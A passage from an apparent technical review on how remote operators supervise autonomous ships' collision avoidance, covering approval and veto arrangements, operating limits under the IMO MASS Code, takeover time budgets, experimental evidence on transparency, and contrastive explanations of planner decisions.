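The data link matters more here than in the other arrangements because no software takes over collision avoidance if the link fails. The Dutch research institute MARIN identified 11 key risk areas in a study of inland vessels under remote navigation. It concluded that losing the connection completely remains a critical concern without a reliable fallback, and that remote navigation is not yet feasible without significant safeguards.

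In the running encounter, if the link drops halfway through the turn, the outcome depends on what own ship does next. If it carries on to the ordered course of 030, it passes 1.25 miles astern of the target. If it steadies on the course it has reached, it comes within a mile of the target unless it has already reached about 26 degrees.

### Taking advice

An operator who receives advice still has to carry out the manoeuvre, and so needs everything that an operator who steers needs. The advised operator also needs to see the suggested turn, the predicted clearance and which side it is on, and the vessels and assumptions used in the prediction.

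A 2022 trial gives some idea of how navigators use advice. Nineteen Swedish navigators, seven of them fourth-year students, tried Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), a system from the marine technology company Wärtsilä. In a bridge simulator, each handled one of three ships that met in the same waters. The scenarios lasted about 25 minutes, some with AIM and some without, and the navigators then discussed them in group interviews.

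AIM suggests changes of course or speed and can show on the chart how a manoeuvre would unfold. Participants felt that this preview contributed most to safety, because a radar picture shows only the present. They also compared AIM's suggestions with their own plans. One participant called AIM a "buddy", and when a suggestion matched their plan, participants took it as confirmation.

Participants quickly dismissed AIM when a suggestion conflicted with their plan early in a scenario, and some considered it potentially dangerous. They seemed more tolerant of a later conflict if the first suggestions had matched their plan. Several called AIM a black box and wanted to know how it produced its suggestions, though they recognised that more information could overload them.

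AIM assumes that other ships will hold their course and speed, and it evaluates traffic only in relation to own ship. Participants missed having an overview of what the other ships might have to do to avoid each other. In the encounter with the parallel target, the operator needs that information to judge whether the ordinary turn is safe.

The evidence is mainly from interviews, so it shows what the navigators valued, not whether they kept safer distances. They worked on a simulated bridge in calm weather and good visibility. An operator ashore would have less to compare a suggestion with, and would probably depend more on seeing the assumptions behind it. The researchers set AIM's limit for the closest point of approach (CPA) at half a mile, so AIM would probably have suggested nothing in the running encounter.

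### Approval and veto

To approve a turn, the operator needs the same three items, plus a second source for the target's speed and a deadline for answering. The operator needs steering controls only if they reject the turn.

A request for approval goes out of date quickly. If the operator approves the 30-degree turn after six minutes, own ship clears the target by only 0.79 miles. By then, it would have to turn 35 degrees to stay a mile away. The system could withdraw the request after three minutes or replace it with the larger turn, but the display has to make the change obvious, because an operator who has checked that the water is clear on a course of 030 still needs to check 035.

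An operator who can veto a turn must also be shown when the turn will start and what own ship will do if the operator stops it. If a veto only cancels the turn, own ship stays on the course that crosses half a mile ahead of the target, which the operator is unlikely to want. An operator who rejects the 9-degree turn therefore needs an alternative ready to order, shown with its predicted clearance.

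Operators need the same information about a plan under a veto as under approval, because they have to make the same judgement in both cases to find the one plan that is wrong. Designers may be tempted to show less under a veto, since most plans will go ahead without any input. The two arrangements differ in how much time operators have and what happens if they miss the message.

### Operating limits

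Between calls, an on-call operator only has to decide whether the ship should still be left to navigate on its own. The operator cannot decide this from the traffic picture or the plan, because both come from a system that may no longer be working in the conditions it was designed for. The operator needs to know what those conditions are and how close the ship is to leaving them.

Examples of such limits in the IMO's MASS Code include wind, sea state, visibility, water depth and current, the area in which the data link works, and traffic density, such as a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles.

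The distance to a limit is most useful when shown as a time. Suppose the system needs three miles of visibility, and visibility is now five miles but falling by a mile every six minutes. It will reach the limit in 12 minutes, but the 30-degree turn does not reach its closest approach until 18. The system would then call for help in the middle of the manoeuvre, with the target 2.4 miles away and six minutes left. A display of "visibility 5, limit 3" gives no warning of this, but an operator who sees "limit in 12 minutes" can start studying the encounter now.

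A ship can reach some limits without warning. A radar, for example, usually works until it fails, so the closest thing to a margin is a second radar. The Code therefore lists the loss of a backup as a condition that should raise an alert.

The Code also separates the limits of one system from the limits of the whole ship, which it calls the operational envelope. If the cameras can't see through fog but the ship can still sail safely by radar, it is in a degraded state and may continue. If the ship leaves its envelope, it should enter a fallback state that its designers defined in advance, and notify the operator.

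Whether a fallback state is safe can depend on the traffic. Suppose the fallback is to stop, and own ship can stop instantly. If it stopped now, the target would pass 4.2 miles ahead. If it held its course for 21 minutes and then stopped, it would lie on the target's track with the target 0.7 miles, or about four minutes, away.

A ship's call for help has to include the reason, the time left to respond, what the ship is doing in the meantime, and how close that will bring it to other vessels. The operator also needs the full traffic picture, since they have not been following events.

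### Who should notice that a limit has been passed?

Van de Merwe's 2023 talk left open whether the operator or the system should detect that the ship has left the conditions it can handle. The IMO's Code has since assigned this task mainly to the system. An autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is within its operational design domain, and there should be an alert if a critical system leaves that domain or is about to. Operators should also be able to tell when conditions on the ship or in the centre depart from the operational envelope.

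This is the right default for an operator on call. Three ships with six limits each would give the operator 18 margins to watch, and the on-call arrangement is meant to make continuous watching unnecessary.

A system can detect a breach only if it can measure the condition and the measurement does not depend on whatever has gone wrong. Suppose the limit is two vessels within six miles. If the system detects the crossing target and the parallel target but not the drifting motorboat, it counts two vessels instead of three and raises no alert.

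A separate count from the raw radar echoes, or from a shore traffic service, might catch this. The operator has to detect conditions that no instrument measures well, such as a fleet of small boats gathering near the route. The display should list those conditions by name, and the operator could check for them at set times. Telling operators to watch for "anything unusual" would leave them responsible for limits that nobody has described.

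### What the experiments compared

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir's review of 17 experiments, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, sorts the experiments into three groups by what participants had to do. The effects of showing more about the automation differ between the groups.

| Participants' task | Experiments | Effect of more transparency |
|---|---|---|
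| Answer the system's proposals | 6 | Usually better decisions, with no change in workload; mixed effects on response time |
| Supervise, and take over if necessary | 5 | Mostly better awareness and performance and lower workload, with some exceptions |
| Monitor only | 6 | Unclear |

Accepting or rejecting a system's proposals corresponds most closely to the operator's role under advice and approval. In three experiments, participants accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the incorrect ones when they could see more of the system's reasoning. In a fourth, seeing more of it had no effect on these decisions. With more of the reasoning visible, responses were faster in two of the experiments, slower in one and no different in another. Only one experiment measured situation awareness, which improved on a test that questioned participants about the situation but not when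 they rated their own awareness.

In the experiments on supervision, the participants' role was closer to holding a veto or being on call, but the experiments vary a lot. In two experiments by the same research group, participants watched several drones and steered them away from hazards. They had better awareness and less workload when they were shown the drones' flight paths and capabilities. In another experiment, participants watched a simple robot follow a track and returned it to the track whenever it strayed. More text from the robot increased their workload without improving their awareness or performance.

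The closest match to an operator on call is the third of three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators. A program started up a whole simulated plant by itself, and the operators had to step in when it was interrupted. Extra displays showing what the program was doing did not improve awareness or workload, and the operators detected fewer deviations in the plant with them. Performance had improved in the first two experiments, which placed the information beside the individual components it described.

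The review suggests that operators could not watch the plant and the program at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention. A remote operator with traffic on one screen and the system's status on another could have the same problem. Putting the limits and the plan on the chart, next to the ships they concern, would be safer.

None of the 17 experiments took place at sea, and 12 used participants who were not experts in the task, typically students or local residents. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. The six experiments on monitoring provide little evidence about ships, because participants could not intervene and most of the experiments did not measure performance. The evidence is therefore reasonably good that people judge proposals better when they can see the reasons, but much weaker for operators whom the system rarely calls.

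### Several ships at once

An operator with several ships needs an overview that shows which one to attend to. The table gives an example with three ships, where the first is own ship in the running encounter.

| Ship | Situation | CPA on present course | Time left for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The 30-degree turn is waiting for approval | 0.54 miles, in 23 minutes | 3 minutes |
| B | A turn to avoid a ferry is waiting for approval | 0.2 miles, in 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
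| C | Empty water, operator on call; visibility is falling towards the limit | None | 12 minutes |

To rank the ships correctly, software must take into account the operator's authority over each one. A list ordered by closest point of approach (CPA) would put ship B first and leave out ship C. The operator should instead attend to A, then C, then B, in order of time left. But if the operator were on call for ship A as well, A would turn without asking the operator, and C would come first.

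The overview therefore has to show, for each ship, which arrangement is in force, how long the operator has to make the next decision and what the ship will do if the operator makes none. It also has to show the time to the nearest operating limit and the state of the data link. The arrangement is the easiest of these to overlook, because it may change during a voyage while the traffic picture stays the same. An operator who believes that ship A will turn unless vetoed, when it is waiting for approval, will let it cross half a mile ahead of the target.

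The classification society DNV included a fleet of ten small uncrewed ferries under remote supervision as a case in a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency. Even at five items per ship, ten ferries would make 50 items. An overview could list the ships in order of time left and give full details only for the first few, provided that a ship with a broken link never drops to the bottom for lack of data.

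If two ships need a decision at the same moment, the operator has to pass one to a colleague, because ranking them does not help. Under the IMO's Code, alerts should be grouped by ship, and the operator should be able to delegate a ship's alerts to another workstation. The Code also classes an abnormal situation that affects more than one ship as an alarm. Where practicable, one situation should produce only one alert, which would avoid separate messages about the same target's speed, CPA and bearing.

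The Code sets no maximum number of ships per operator. Each ship needs its own minimum staffing document, and a centre with several ships needs an approved plan for sharing out the watches. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a review of the original assumptions. The section on time covers the measured effect of supervising three ships.

### What the MASS Code asks for

The Code, which the IMO adopted in May 2026, covers cargo ships and is still voluntary. According to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), it expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032. The 2030 date given by The Maritime Executive is therefore the expected adoption date.

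The Code distinguishes autonomous functions from remotely operated ones, rather than using the five arrangements. It leaves further detail to a document called the concept of operations, which must set out, for each phase of a voyage, whether a person or software performs each function, who supervises it and from where. A designer could use this document to work out which decisions the operator will face.

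Several of the IMO's provisions bear directly on what operators can see and do:

- They should be able to understand the system's outputs, verify its decisions "as appropriate", and override it.
- The means of override should be simple, work immediately and not depend on the system it overrides.
- An alert should give enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and choose an action.
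- The navigation system should make its information and "all analysis" accessible as necessary.
- Operators should have enough time to become aware of the situation before they take responsibility for a watch.

Remote operators should have at least the qualifications required by the international convention on seafarers' training, plus training in remote operation. Every ship has one master at a time, who may be ashore if nobody is aboard but should be on the ship if anyone is. On a ship like *Marit*, which still carried two people in July 2026, the operator ashore would not be the master under the Code and would need to know what the master was doing.

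An operator on call does not fit easily with the Code, under which operators should always be "able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions without risk to the outcome. They should also have "ample time and sufficient information", but the Code does not quantify either. In the example with falling visibility, the operator would take over a ship six minutes from its closest approach to another. Whether six minutes is ample depends on what the operator already knows, which is a good reason to show that the ship is nearing a limit well before the call.

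This vagueness is deliberate, because the Code sets goals and leaves the means to designers and national authorities. It probably makes sense while so few of these ships exist. But it means designers can't learn from the Code whether a display must include the predicted clearance or the target speed used to calculate it.

### How classification societies divide it up

Classification societies use categories that are closer to the five arrangements. DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping* describes four. Remote control matches steering, and decision support matches advice. Under supervised autonomy, the system acts without waiting for the operator, but the operator learns of its intentions in real time and can stop it, as with a veto. Under full autonomy, the operator steps in only in exceptional circumstances.

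Approval is closest to decision support, since a person decides each time, but it has no category of its own. Once the operator approves a manoeuvre, the software carries it out. Unlike an officer who has taken advice and is already at the controls, an operator who has approved a turn therefore needs to see whether the ship is making it.

DNV has offered class notations based on these categories since January 2025. The notations also record the function concerned, such as navigation, and whether control is aboard, ashore or split between the two. They build on DNV's *Autonomous and remotely operated ships* (2021), a guideline with technical advice on control centres. Its two concepts for navigation are a decision support system for an officer aboard and a watch kept entirely from shore. Neither quite covers a person ashore supervising software that avoids collisions by itself, which now falls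 under supervised autonomy.

The American Bureau of Shipping instead grades autonomous functions by how closely people supervise them. For instance, the notation "AUTONOMOUS (NAV, OP2, RO2)" means that operators aboard and ashore both supervise autonomous navigation periodically. The level of supervision and the consequences of a failure determine the function's risk category.

A designer needs both kinds of grading, because an operator can use a veto only while looking at the ship. The running encounter takes 23 minutes from beginning to closest approach, so an operator who checked own ship every half hour could miss it completely. That operator would need an alert before the turn to have a chance to veto it.

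## How the time left to act limits what can be used

An alert is useful only if the operator can still act on it. When the other ship in the running example is six miles away, the operator has time to compare its radar and AIS speeds, read why the system chose its plan, and call the ship. At three miles, the operator may have time for only one of these.

### What the time budget has to cover

The time budget runs from the alert, or the first sign of trouble, to the last moment at which action still works. In that time the operator has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and send a command, and the ship has to respond. The five times together must fit within the budget $T$:

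$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{send}} + t_{\text{respond}} \le T$$

In the running encounter, the ships start six miles apart. They are three miles apart after 11.6 minutes and two miles apart after 15.6. If own ship must start its turn by the time the target is two miles away, an alert at six miles leaves about 15.6 minutes to act, and an alert at three miles leaves about 3.9, a quarter of that time.

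The table shows one way of spending the shorter budget. The times are only illustrative.

| Part | What happens | Assumed time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The operator turns from another ship to this one | 30 seconds |
| Understanding | The operator sees that own ship must give way and will pass too close | 2 minutes |
| Deciding | The operator chooses a turn | 30 seconds |
| Sending | The command crosses the data link | 5 seconds |
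| Response | The ship begins to swing | 30 seconds |

This adds up to 3 minutes 35 seconds, which leaves about 20 seconds to spare. After an alert at six miles, the same operator would have 12 minutes to spare. A better display can shorten the first three parts but not the last, so an operator has less time to read information when the ship is slow to respond to its rudder.

Without an alert, the operator may not notice an encounter until the time to act has run out. Zhang and colleagues describe a plan in which one operator supervises up to six ships in quiet open water and spends about 10 minutes of every hour on each. If those 10 minutes come in one block and the encounter can begin at any moment, there is a 57 percent chance that the 15.6 minutes left to act will fall entirely between two checks on that ship.

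Operators may take longer to decide if they expect trouble for stepping in, and a display can't make up for the lost time. Aarset (2026), in *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?*, reports that two researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology have asked whether penalties for taking control could influence safety decisions.

### What a minute of reading costs

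The two-mile deadline is a simplification, because how late the ship can act depends on which action it takes. For each turn to starboard, the next table shows how long own ship can wait and still clear the target by a mile. It assumes that the ship turns instantly.

| Turn to starboard | Latest start (minutes) | Distance between the ships then (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 degrees | 3.2 | 5.2 |
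| 45 degrees | 9.7 | 3.5 |
| 60 degrees | 12.9 | 2.7 |
| 90 degrees | 16.2 | 1.8 |

At two miles from the target, own ship would have to turn about 82 degrees to stay a mile away. By then, the 30-degree turn that was a good plan at the start would bring the ships within 100 metres of each other.

The longer an operator spends reading, therefore, the larger the turn the ship needs, even if the operator meets the deadline. If the alert comes at three miles, an immediate turn of 53 degrees is enough. If the operator takes three minutes to understand the situation, the ship needs to turn about 73 degrees. The larger turn takes the ship further off its route and may bring it close to other vessels, which the operator then has to check as well.

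### Twenty seconds or sixty

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested how well people step in when time is short. Thirty-two participants, half navigators and half regular video game players, supervised simulated vessels. The researchers varied how long participants had been watching (5 or 30 minutes), how many vessels they supervised (one or three), how long they had to act (20 or 60 seconds), and whether they had a decision support system.

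Each participant first dealt with a handover and then with a takeover. Participants performed worse with three vessels, with less time and without decision support. Longer monitoring made them more bored but had only minor effects on their performance. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall.

An earlier version of the same title, by Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023), reported the last two results differently. In that version, monitoring time affected performance in combination with time pressure, and gamers had an advantage in some combinations of conditions. Both results are probably too unstable to base staffing decisions on.

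Cheng and colleagues reported the size of the effects, using collision data from the same larger experiment. The vessel was a virtual copy of *milliAmpere2*, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry that crosses a 100-metre canal in Trondheim at 3 knots. The ferry stopped by itself to let one boat pass, which left it in the path of another boat approaching at about 5 knots. If the participant did nothing, the second boat hit the ferry after 20 or 60 seconds.

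With 60 seconds, every participant took control before the collision. With 20 seconds, the share who managed it depended on the other conditions:

| With 20 seconds to act | Warning on screen | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| One ferry, light traffic | 100% | 75% |
| Three ferries, heavy traffic | 75% | 0% |

With the four conditions weighted equally, the success rate fell from 100 percent to about 63 percent when operators had only 20 seconds. In those 20-second trials, a warning raised the rate from about 38 percent to 88 percent, and having one ferry instead of three raised it by the same amount. The statistical evidence was strongest for the effect of available time (p < 0.0001), followed by the warning (p = 0.007) and the number of ferries (p = 0.035).

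The zero in the table comes from only a few trials, because the 32 participants were spread over eight combinations of conditions. Participants with three ferries also had 15 boats around them, while those with one ferry had fewer than 10, so the comparison doesn't show how much harm the extra ferries would do by themselves.

Taking control "in time" includes pressing the button a second before the crash, so Cheng and colleagues also used a stricter measure. It required the ferry to be further from both boats than the combined length of the vessels when the participant took over. In their statistical model, the chance of meeting this standard was 69 percent with 60 seconds and 20 percent with 20 seconds. Ten sessions ended in a collision before the participant took control, and three more did afterwards.

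The running encounter is much slower, and even an alert at three miles leaves almost four times the longer of the two periods. But a cargo ship, unlike a small ferry, cannot stop within a few metres, and its operator has to consider what a turn will lead to several minutes later. The experiment is better evidence about which conditions make an urgent takeover fail than about how many seconds a ship's operator needs. It also provides little evidence about whether operators would notice a request to take over, because the researchers required participants to keep watching the screens and made sure they could see and hear the request.

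### Masters called to the bridge

Ships already have a routine for bringing in someone who has not been watching. The officer of the watch calls the master, who comes to the bridge, finds out what is going on and takes charge if necessary. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), asked 47 master mariners about such calls. Thirty-eight had been called in an emergency, an average of about 11 times.

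The masters estimated that they needed 2.9 minutes in an emergency to reach the bridge and understand enough to make decisions, and 6.1 minutes in routine cases. They then recalled particular emergencies:

| | Most recent emergency call | Most stressful call |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the bridge and understand | 3.2 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| Time available before it was too late | 10.3 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

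Masters responded about as fast to stressful calls as to other calls, although the stressful ones left them less time. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that masters hurry to the bridge in any case and find out how urgent the problem is when they get there. Stressful calls were most often about collision avoidance, perhaps because officers had called too late.

In the running example, 3.1 minutes would use up most of the time available after an alert at three miles, leaving about 50 seconds to decide, send the command and wait for the ship to respond. An alert at six miles would leave more than 12 minutes for these steps.

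Average response times are a poor basis for setting alarms, however, because slow responses matter most. Nine of the 47 masters said they needed five minutes in an emergency, and some needed up to 10. In five minutes, the ships in the running example get 1.3 miles closer. The masters' experience had practically no correlation with their response times.

### Why a control room is different

These times apply directly to a ship whose small crew does not have to keep a continuous watch, since someone still has to walk to the bridge. They apply only partly to a control room, where the operator is already at the console, so 3.1 minutes may overstate the time needed. The survey did not separate the time spent walking from the time spent understanding the situation, so subtracting a fixed amount for the walk would be a guess.

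Other differences make the operator slower. A master reaching the bridge finds an officer who has been following events and can explain them. A master also has only one ship to think about, whereas an operator ashore may have just been dealing with a different ship in different waters and has to put that traffic picture aside before building a new one.

The times also come from memory. Masters reported when they felt ready to decide, and nobody checked whether they had understood the situation correctly. After a frightening experience, people may misremember three minutes as two or five. Three minutes is a reasonable starting point for simulator trials with remote operators, but not a reasonable design limit.

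The masters' opinion of alarms may apply better to remote operators. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 masters rated the officer's handover as effective. For the messages and alarms on the bridge, 18 rated them effective, 8 partly effective and 11 ineffective. An alarm usually identifies a limit that the ship has crossed, such as a CPA below half a mile. An officer can add that the other ship hasn't answered the radio or has already altered course twice.

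### Designing the handover

A good handover would be more like the officer's account than the alarm. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, Thomas Porathe of NTNU proposes a display for "quickly getting into the loop", which opens automatically when a ship raises an alarm. It shows the present situation at a glance, along with the system's interpretation of it and planned action, and gives the operator simple controls for overriding the system. A timer counts down to when the operator must decide, and the display states what the system will do otherwise.

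Porathe intends the display for decisions that take effect within the next one to ten minutes. When only seconds are left, the system should take full responsibility without asking the operator. The ferry experiment supports this, because an operator with three ferries and no warning had practically no chance of responding in time when given 20 seconds. Designers should not count a person as a safeguard then.

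The system should also always have a plan, and may already be carrying it out when it alerts the operator. If the system acts while the operator is still reading, a slow response is less dangerous. Porathe contrasts this with Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the automation handed control to pilots who could not make sense of their instruments, and all 228 people aboard died.

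In the running example, the display might open with this message: "Crossing ship from starboard, 3 miles. Turning 60 degrees to starboard, will pass 1.2 miles astern. Called because radar and AIS disagree on its speed." An operator could read this in a few seconds and would know what to check.

The proposed timer needs more thought. At three miles, own ship has 1.3 minutes left to start a 60-degree turn and 4.6 minutes to start a 90-degree turn. A single countdown would be misleading for at least one of them, so each option in the list should have its own. If the ship is already turning, the countdown shows the time left to choose a different option, rather than the time left to avoid the target.

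A system's design can also use up the operator's time before the display opens. In the process that Zhang and colleagues describe, the system first tries to solve the problem itself within a set period. This is sensible when 15 minutes remain, but when only 3.9 minutes remain, a two-minute attempt would leave the operator less than two minutes. It would be safer to alert the operator when the attempt begins and cancel the alert if the attempt succeeds.

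Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis that found about 51 percent more ways for control to go wrong when the operator is steering than when supervising. After pressing the button to take over, the operator therefore still needs confirmation that control has passed, the course and speed at that moment, and a note of any part of the manoeuvre that the system has left unfinished. Otherwise, an operator who takes over halfway through a 60-degree turn may not realise that the ship is still swinging.

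Porathe's display is a concept, and the pandemic prevented interviews or focus groups with users. Porathe acknowledges a weakness that would remain even after testing, which is that the display won't open if the system fails to detect a problem, and will show the wrong information and waste the operator's time if the system assesses it incorrectly.

### A copy of the software ashore

Porathe's second proposal keeps an operator who has been following events from losing track of them when the link to the ship fails. The control centre runs a copy of the ship's decision software, which receives the same sensor data and so should reach the same decisions. If the link fails, the copy continues from the last data it received. The operator sees a simulated picture instead of a blank screen, and does not have to work out the situation from scratch when the link returns.

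In the running example, the copy would stay quite accurate as long as both ships behaved as expected. If the target turned 30 degrees to starboard just after the link failed, the simulated target would be about 160 metres from the real one after one minute and 480 metres after three. The real autonomous ship would detect the turn and might change its plan, while the copy ashore would continue with the old one. Porathe expects the simulation to become obsolete soon, although AIS signals picked up by other ships or coastal stations could keep it useful for longer.

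A simulated picture must therefore look different from a live one, and should show how long ago the last data arrived. An operator who mistook it for live data might feel well informed but not know what had changed since then.

### Layers that open on request

Porathe also hides some detail until the operator asks for it. A sketch for a small ferry lists the steps of the crossing with the time each should take, and the operator can open any step to see its details. When another boat approaches, the sketch shows the chosen path as a solid green line, other paths that comply with the COLREGs as dashed green lines, and paths that do not comply as yellow and red lines. The operator can see the alternatives without reading about them and can click to select one.

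This works well if the operator knows what to ask. An operator who sees that radar and AIS disagree can open the sensor data and ignore the rest. But asking takes time, and someone who has just been called to an unfamiliar encounter may not know which layer holds the answer. With 50 seconds left, opening the wrong layer could easily leave too little time to avoid a collision.

The first screen should therefore always show what triggered the alarm, since the system has that information even when it has little else. Details that the operator must click to open are better suited to the 12 spare minutes after an early alert.

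### Displays that adapt

Software can also save the operator time by choosing what to show. Saghafian and colleagues conclude from their review that designers need guidelines for this approach, known as adaptive transparency.

Zhang and colleagues describe how such a display could work. Software would track the state of the ship and the traffic, along with signs of the operator's state, such as how quickly they respond, their workload and how often they have intervened. It would use this information to choose whether to show an overview, the reasons for the plan, the uncertainty, the alternatives, or a short explanation for an emergency takeover.

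The time budget is probably the best thing for a display to adapt to, because software can calculate it from the same data as the CPA. After an alert at six miles, the display could first show the plan and the reasons side by side. After an alert at three miles, it could show the plan, its clearance, its deadline and the cause of the alarm, with everything else one click away.

Adapting the display to the operator is riskier. Saghafian and colleagues review an experiment by Li and colleagues in which one operator managed two ships. Experienced operators reported less mental workload than less experienced ones but took longer, which Saghafian and colleagues attribute to a cautious strategy. A display that treated slow responses as a sign of overload could take information away from experienced operators who were being careful.

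A screen that rearranges itself in an emergency can also slow operators down, because they have to find items that have moved. Keeping the plan, clearance and deadline in the same place at every level of detail, and adding or removing only what surrounds them, would avoid most of this delay. Zhang and colleagues' scheme is a proposal, and no one has yet measured whether it would make takeovers faster.

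### Reasons when there is no time to read them

In urgent cases, operators seem to need the system's reasoning most when they have the least time to read it. A system is most likely to request help when something unusual has happened, and operators most need an explanation when the plan is unusual. But van de Merwe and colleagues found that navigators took longer to understand a plan when the display included the system's reasoning.

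Other urgent cases are ordinary. If an operator notices the running encounter late, with the target three miles away and open water to starboard, a navigator hardly needs an explanation for a large turn to starboard.

In the encounter with the parallel target, the system plans to slow from 12 knots to 6 because that ship blocks the ordinary turn. If slowing down takes ten minutes, the plan keeps own ship a mile from the crossing target only if it begins within about 20 seconds of the six-mile point. An operator who must approve the plan has no time to find out why the ship isn't turning. If the operator hesitates, the remaining options are worse, such as the 60-degree turn that would only just keep own ship a mile from the parallel target.

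One reply is that the system should show its reasons before the alarm. In this encounter it could have done so nearly eight minutes earlier, when the crossing target was eight miles away and the parallel target was already two miles to starboard. A note on the chart then, such as "Starboard turn blocked by this ship, expect to slow down", would have let the operator consider the plan without hurry and approve it as soon as the request came.

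Staged warnings could fit the information to the time left to act. Hornig, Moser and colleagues (2024) propose three stages for inland vessels in *Three-Stage Predictive Warning System for Human Takeover in Automated Inland Vessels*. For a ship in open water, the first could be a silent note giving the reason, the second a request for a decision, and the third an alarm giving only the plan and its deadline.

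Giving reasons early also has drawbacks. At eight miles, the crossing target may still turn for unrelated reasons, and the system would have to post notes about many encounters that never became a problem. An operator with three ships might stop reading them. The notes also wouldn't help an operator who was busy with another ship the whole time, although the operator could still read them when the alarm sounded.

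There is weaker evidence for giving operators reasons early than for giving them warnings. In the ferry experiment, the warning made a large difference when participants had 20 seconds, but it appeared at the same time as the hazard, with an instruction to take over. This shows that people respond better when something draws their attention to a problem. The experiment did not test whether they also decide better after reading the reasons in advance. Another experiment could test this by showing the same explanation either five minutes before an alarm or together with it.

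Some problems come without warning. Steering can fail in the middle of a turn, and a small boat may first appear on radar a mile ahead. Nobody can explain these problems in advance, so the only way to save time is to give the operator less to check.

An operator with little time left can choose a plan that tolerates errors in the data. Suppose the target's speed could be as low as 5 knots instead of 10. At 5 knots, a 30-degree turn at six miles would take the ship within 0.17 miles of the target, so the operator would have to settle the speed before approving the turn. With a 60-degree turn at three miles, the ship would still pass 0.95 miles away. This turn is clumsier and takes the ship further off its route, but an operator with a minute left could accept it without knowing which sensor was right.

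## Deciding whether to accept or override a manoeuvre

However much time is left, the operator must either accept the system's plan or override it, and understanding the plan is only part of that decision. Suppose again that the system in the example encounter estimates the target's speed at 15 knots when it is actually 10, and plans to turn 9 degrees to starboard. Even an operator who fully understands this plan could accept it, and the ships would then collide.

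An operator can get this decision wrong in two ways. The table shows both, using plans from the running encounter and from the version with the parallel target.

| | The plan is sound | The plan is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts | The 30-degree turn passes 1.25 miles astern | The 9-degree turn hits the target |
| Operator overrides | A 30-degree turn replaces the slowdown and passes 0.52 miles from the parallel target | A 30-degree turn replaces the 9-degree turn and passes 1.25 miles astern |

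A display that makes operators more willing to accept every plan improves their decisions when the plan is sound and worsens them when it is wrong. To find out whether the display helps, researchers need to measure separately how many sound plans operators accept and how many wrong plans they override, because a single acceptance rate combines the two kinds of plan.

### Transparency and explanation

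The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes display transparency from explainability. Display transparency means showing in real time what the system is doing. Explainability means giving the reasons for an action or recommendation, usually after the system has chosen it. In the running example, the planned track and predicted clearance are part of display transparency, and the reason for not turning to port is an explanation.

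The committee expects people in fast-moving situations to decide mainly from the live display, because they cannot absorb long explanations when they are busy. In those situations, explanations would mostly improve their general understanding of the system, which helps them next time. With more time, both the display and explanations could affect the decision. An encounter that lasts 23 minutes may leave room for a short explanation.

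### Comparing the plan with an alternative

People who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened instead of something else. A navigator would probably ask why the ship is turning to starboard rather than to port, and would not want to see everything the software calculated. A contrastive explanation answers this kind of question, and Jose and colleagues developed a way to produce one for collision avoidance.

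Their method needs a planner that chooses between possible paths by adding up separate costs. Let $\tau$ be a path, $\mathcal{T}$ the set of paths that the planner considers, and $F$ the set of costs. In a given traffic situation, the planner chooses the path with the lowest total:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} \phi(\tau), \qquad \phi(\tau) = \sum_{f \in F} f(\tau).$$

The planner in the study creates its paths by applying different fixed changes to the autopilot's course and speed, then predicting where each would take the ship. It scores each path on seven criteria: collision risk, compliance with the COLREGs, a related criterion for transitions, departures from the autopilot's speed and from its course, and changes from the previous speed and from the previous course.

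To explain its choice, the method compares the chosen path $\tau^*$ with an alternative $\tau'$. It first finds the costs on which the chosen path does better:

$$F_{\text{exp}} = \{\, f \in F \mid f(\tau^*) < f(\tau') \,\}.$$

From these it selects the one with the largest gain:

$$f_{\text{exp}} = \arg\min_{f \in F_{\text{exp}}} \left[\, f(\tau^*) - f(\tau') \,\right].$$

A cost of 46 means nothing to a navigator, so the method replaces it with the closest point of approach (CPA) for collision risk, the rule number for COLREGs compliance, or the size of the change for a departure from the autopilot's course. A template then turns the result into a short sentence.

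The display compares the plan with two alternatives. One is the original route. The other is the cheapest path of a particular kind, such as a port turn or a lower speed:

$$\tau^{\text{alt}} = \arg\min_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}^{\text{alt}}} \phi(\tau),$$

where $\mathcal{T}^{\text{alt}}$ contains only paths of that kind. The researchers picked the kind for each encounter, guessing what a seafarer would want to know.

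They also wanted the explanation to arrive before the manoeuvre. The software therefore simulates the future movement of both ships in five-second steps and reruns the planner at each step. It produces the explanation as soon as the planner departs from the autopilot's course or speed in the simulation, while the real ship is still on its original route.

### A worked example

Suppose the planner in the running encounter compares only three paths and applies only three penalties. The illustrative penalties are 25 points divided by the CPA in miles for collision risk, 20 points for crossing ahead of the target, and 10 points for a 30-degree change of course.

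| Cost | 30 degrees to starboard | Hold course | 30 degrees to port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 20 | 46 | 10 |
| COLREGs | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Change of course | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 66 | 40 |

The starboard turn has the lowest total. Compared with holding course, it scores 26 points lower on collision risk and 20 lower on the COLREGs. The difference in collision risk is larger, so the explanation is "Passes 1.25 miles from the target instead of 0.54." Compared with the port turn, it scores lower only on the COLREGs, so the explanation becomes "Avoids crossing ahead (Rule 15), unlike a turn to port."

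This would help an operator who preferred the port turn for its larger CPA. But the sentence omits that advantage, because the method drops every cost on which the alternative does better. A fuller version could read "Passes closer than a port turn, but does not cross ahead." It takes a second longer to read, but it lets the operator weigh the trade-off.

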